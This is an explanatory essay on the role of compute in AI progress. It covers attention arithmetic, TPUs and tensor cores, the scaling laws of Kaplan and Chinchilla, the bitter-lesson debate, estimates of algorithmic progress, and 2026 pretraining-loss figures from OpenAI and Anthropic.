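*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network without recurrence. A transformer multiplies the list of numbers representing each word by three trained tables of weights to get three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies the word's query by the key of each word in the text, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, as AlexNet's last layer did, and averages the values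 in those proportions.

For example, a word with the query (1, 0) compares itself with two words whose keys are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The scores are 2 and 0, and the shares are e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and 0.12. If the values of the two words are 10 and 20, the result is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2. For a whole text, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, this is

output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

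where softmax is the step that produces the shares, and dividing by the square root of d, the length of each query and key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The formula consists of two matrix products, and no word has to wait for another. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the network can practise predicting every word at once, as long as the program hides the later words from each prediction. A finished transformer still has to write its text one word at a time.

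Attention scores every pair of words, so a text of 1,000 words has a million pairs to score. For short texts, it still takes less computation than recurrence. A layer of attention takes about n² × d multiply-adds for n words, each represented by d numbers, and a recurrent layer takes about n × d². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 1.3 million against 13 million. Vaswani's group trained its larger network for three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs, and it translated English into German better than any earlier system.

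Besides suiting the hardware, the transformer learned more per operation than the LSTM, and its lead widened with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of 1.6 to 29 million weights and compared them by the number of operations, regardless of how fast a chip performs them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as many to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the size of training runs in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The LSTM had only one layer, but the group found that two layers did worse. The result counts against the argument, made in the debate over the hardware lottery, that the speed of GPUs hides how inefficiently transformers learn.

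### Chips built for neural networks

In 2013 Google engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks behind it would double the computing load on the company's data centres. Google designed a chip for these networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in its data centres in 2015. The TPU was a systolic array like those of the 1980s and 1990s. Its 256 × 256 grid of multipliers could do 65,536 multiply-adds in each of 700 million clock cycles a second, or 92 trillion multiplications and additions a second. Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that it ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its generation.

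Intel's ETANN had been fast too, but it failed because hardly anybody had a trained network to run on it. Google had several, with a huge number of users, and built its chip for its own use. The first TPU also avoided the precision problem that had made the earlier neural chips unsuitable for training, because it only ran trained networks, for which multiplying 8-bit whole numbers was precise enough.

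Google's second TPU and Nvidia's V100, both announced in 2017, could train neural networks. The V100 had 640 tensor cores, each of which did 64 multiply-adds on every tick by multiplying two 4 × 4 tables and adding a third. Its peak was about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, eight times what the same chip's ordinary processors could do. The tensor cores worked with 16-bit numbers, which are coarser than the 24-bit numbers with which the Radeon had failed in 2005. To avoid losing tiny changes to the weights, training programs multiply in 16 bits but add the changes to a second copy of every weight, kept in 32 bits.

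The V100's peak speed was about 75 times that of the GTX 580 on which Krizhevsky trained AlexNet. Over the same five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 4,000 came from more chips and longer runs. Evidence from curves persuaded people that so much money would be well spent.

### Scaling laws

Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and published the results in 2017. In each case the error on new examples followed a simple formula,

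error = a × (number of training examples)^(−b) + c

with b between 0.07 and 0.35 depending on the task, and c a floor that no amount of data would remove. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part above the floor is a straight line. Anyone could therefore train a few small networks, draw the line and forecast what a large one would achieve.

Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues did this for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The networks learned to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and their loss, like AlexNet's, was minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. A loss of 3 means a typical probability of e⁻³, or 5%. Kaplan's group found

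- loss ∝ N^(−0.076) for a network with N weights and plenty of data
- loss ∝ D^(−0.095) for a large network trained on D tokens
- loss ∝ C^(−0.050) for training compute C, divided as well as possible between the two

With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05) = 0.89 of what it was. A loss of 3 becomes 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 6.9%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. These gains are small by most standards, but they were steady, and the group saw no sign of them ending.

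Training takes about three multiply-adds per weight per example. Each multiply-add is two FLOP and each token counts as an example, so training a network with N weights on D tokens takes C = 6 × N × D FLOP. Kaplan's group concluded that most of any additional compute should go into a larger network, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the network should be 5.4 times as large and train on only 1.9 times as much text.

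### GPT-3 and the correction

OpenAI tested the forecast the same year. Kaplan's formulas came from networks with at most 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or 630,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. Tom Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the network and reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the loss stayed close to the predicted line, with at most a slight departure at the largest sizes.

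The larger network's abilities were harder to predict than its loss. The model with 13 billion weights solved about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, and the one with 175 billion solved nearly all of them. The compute law predicts only a 12% lower loss for the larger model. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

The earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much data. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher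 had used about the same compute for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of school and university subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for every weight, while GPT-3 trained on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, training compute is C = 6 × N × 20N, where C is the number of floating-point operations and N is the number of weights. By this formula, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

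Gundlach and colleagues list the reasons that later researchers found for Kaplan's error. His networks were small, and he left out the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. He also used a fixed length for the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate is still rising, so it took up a larger share of short runs than of long ones. At small sizes the two recipes cost about the same, so the mistake became visible only when companies spent a great deal of money on large training runs. Hoffmann's recipe still reduced the cost less than tenfold for most training runs in the following years.

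Chinchilla's balance minimises the compute used in training but does not account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. A company that answers billions of requests therefore prefers a smaller network trained for longer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum.

### The bitter lesson

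Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, had drawn a general conclusion from such results in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. Over 70 years, he wrote, methods that use more computation had proved "the most effective, and by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their own understanding into programs, which helped for a while and pleased the researchers. Then progress stopped, and once computers were fast enough, simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook these programs. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own knowledge to matter.

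The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*. His best example was the convolutional network, which Sutton had used as evidence for vision. Its designers had to notice that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, and build this into the network by sharing weights. Brooks also thought Sutton ignored the human work of designing networks and collecting training data, and the energy that large computations use. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, added that learning needs data as well as computation, and that built-in knowledge works better where data are scarce.

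Work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google put this dispute to the test in 2020. They cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer, a network with almost no built-in knowledge of images, as if they were words. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After training first on 14 million to 300 million pictures, it did better than they did. Roughly ten or more times as much data therefore made up for the missing built-in knowledge. The result supports Brooks and Welling when about a million pictures are available, and Sutton when there are a hundred million. It also means the Bell Labs group was right to share weights, because it had only 7,291 zip-code digits.

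Sutton does not think language models fully support his lesson. In a 2025 interview he pointed out that they use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from text that people wrote, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### What better algorithms were worth

Researchers usually compare compute with technique by measuring how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. MIT CSAIL's summary of the work, *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, adds that compute still contributed more, and that its share of the gains grew because algorithms improved at a steady pace while spending accelerated.

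Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In a small modern transformer, they replaced improvements such as the activation function, the normalization and the method of choosing step sizes with older versions, one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains since the LSTM multiply to 21.7, but all the improvements together made a network only 7.9 times as efficient, because their effects partly overlap.

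Most of the rest came from two changes whose value depends on scale. The group estimates that replacing LSTMs with transformers was worth a factor of 352 at the compute levels of 2023, and that correcting Kaplan's division of the budget was worth another 3.7. Together with the smaller changes, they account for a factor of 3,360, with the two big changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory with the computers of 2012 would have seen little of this gain. The figures are extrapolated from networks thousands of times smaller than the ones they describe, but if they are roughly right, much of what people count as algorithmic progress depends on having a large computer.

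Patel and Han combined each year's published network recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, and measured the trained models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs took only 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train AlexNet, so they warn that careful selection of text may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They think the recipes mainly helped by keeping enormous runs from failing when gradients explode or memory runs out, which made it possible for companies to use more compute.

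| Study | What it compared | Gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models linked across many tests | about 6× a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Trained models, extrapolated to 2023 | 3,360× since the LSTM |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 12.0× from data, 3.7× from recipes |

The figure of six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. Tests for AI are soon too easy, so models from different years have often taken none in common. Ho's group gave every model a capability and every test a difficulty, and assumed

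score = sigmoid(steepness of the test × (capability − difficulty))

The formula puts three models of different ages on one scale if the oldest and middle models share one test and the middle and newest share another. Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on this scale.

Whether compute or methods contributed more depends on which estimate of progress in methods one accepts. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold, methods supply 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve sixfold, they supply 56%. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute others need to match a leading model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A reader objected in a comment that this result is driven by a few models, such as Grok 3, that are easy to beat because their makers used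 a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The study fitted the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 on a hard multiple-choice test to training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute raised the logarithm of the odds of a right answer by 0.79, so a model that got half the questions right would get 69%. Improvements shared by the whole field had the same effect over the period as 7.5 times the compute, while the compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

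The weak point of that frontier result is its reliance on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. By the group's formula of six FLOP per weight per token, Meta's Llama 2, the best model at the start of the period, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks too high.

### Is scaling giving out?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had persuaded Krizhevsky to train AlexNet, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies had liked scaling, he said, because they knew what they would get for their money. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers". He pointed out that AlexNet had needed two GPUs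 and the transformer no more than 64.

Sara Hooker, who had attributed the rise of deep learning to a lucky match with GPUs in her hardware lottery argument, made a similar case the next month in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argued that the link between compute and performance had become unreliable. Small new models were beating much larger ones from a few years before, and scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is a poor guide to what it can do.

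Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support Sutskever's account of the years before he spoke. They give the loss of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. This has little in common with the layer-wise pretraining of 2006. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from the stages after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

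The pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for the evaluation organisation METR that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The test data was a small amount of OpenAI's own program code, so the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

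*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a mundane explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. On this reading, practical problems had stalled scaling, but it had not reached its limit. Sutskever was right that research was needed, and that research let scaling continue.

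### The 2026 figures from Anthropic

In December 2026 Anthropic responded to OpenAI with its own curves, by Jared Kaplan, who had written the scaling laws of 2020 and later co-founded the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

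If the largest runs had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, they would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, at least 15 times what most Claude models used. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that Anthropic's statement about "most" models is compatible with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since American state laws use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models to regulate and the company has argued for a lower limit. But it knows its own training runs, and its rivals and regulators can now hold it to a precise statement.

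The figures for individual models appear in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
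| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining but scores below both o1 and o3. This supports Hooker's complaint that loss is a poor guide, and it weakens the conclusion that Mertens and colleagues drew from treating GPT-4.5 as the best model of its time. The scores aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

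The same table is evidence against the idea that progress was running out. Both companies improved their pretraining and their final scores in 2026, and Anthropic's unreleased model is 6.9 points ahead of its best public one. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index had already been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

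Reinforcement learning takes compute too, and so does the search for better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, for generating artificial training text and for reinforcement learning, even if the final training run is modest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

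software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If research progress scales with experiment compute to the power 0.45 and with the number of researchers to the power 0.55, doubling the compute alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling the researchers alone speeds it up by 46%. Nobody has measured these exponents precisely. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share drops below half once the extra compute for experiments is counted.
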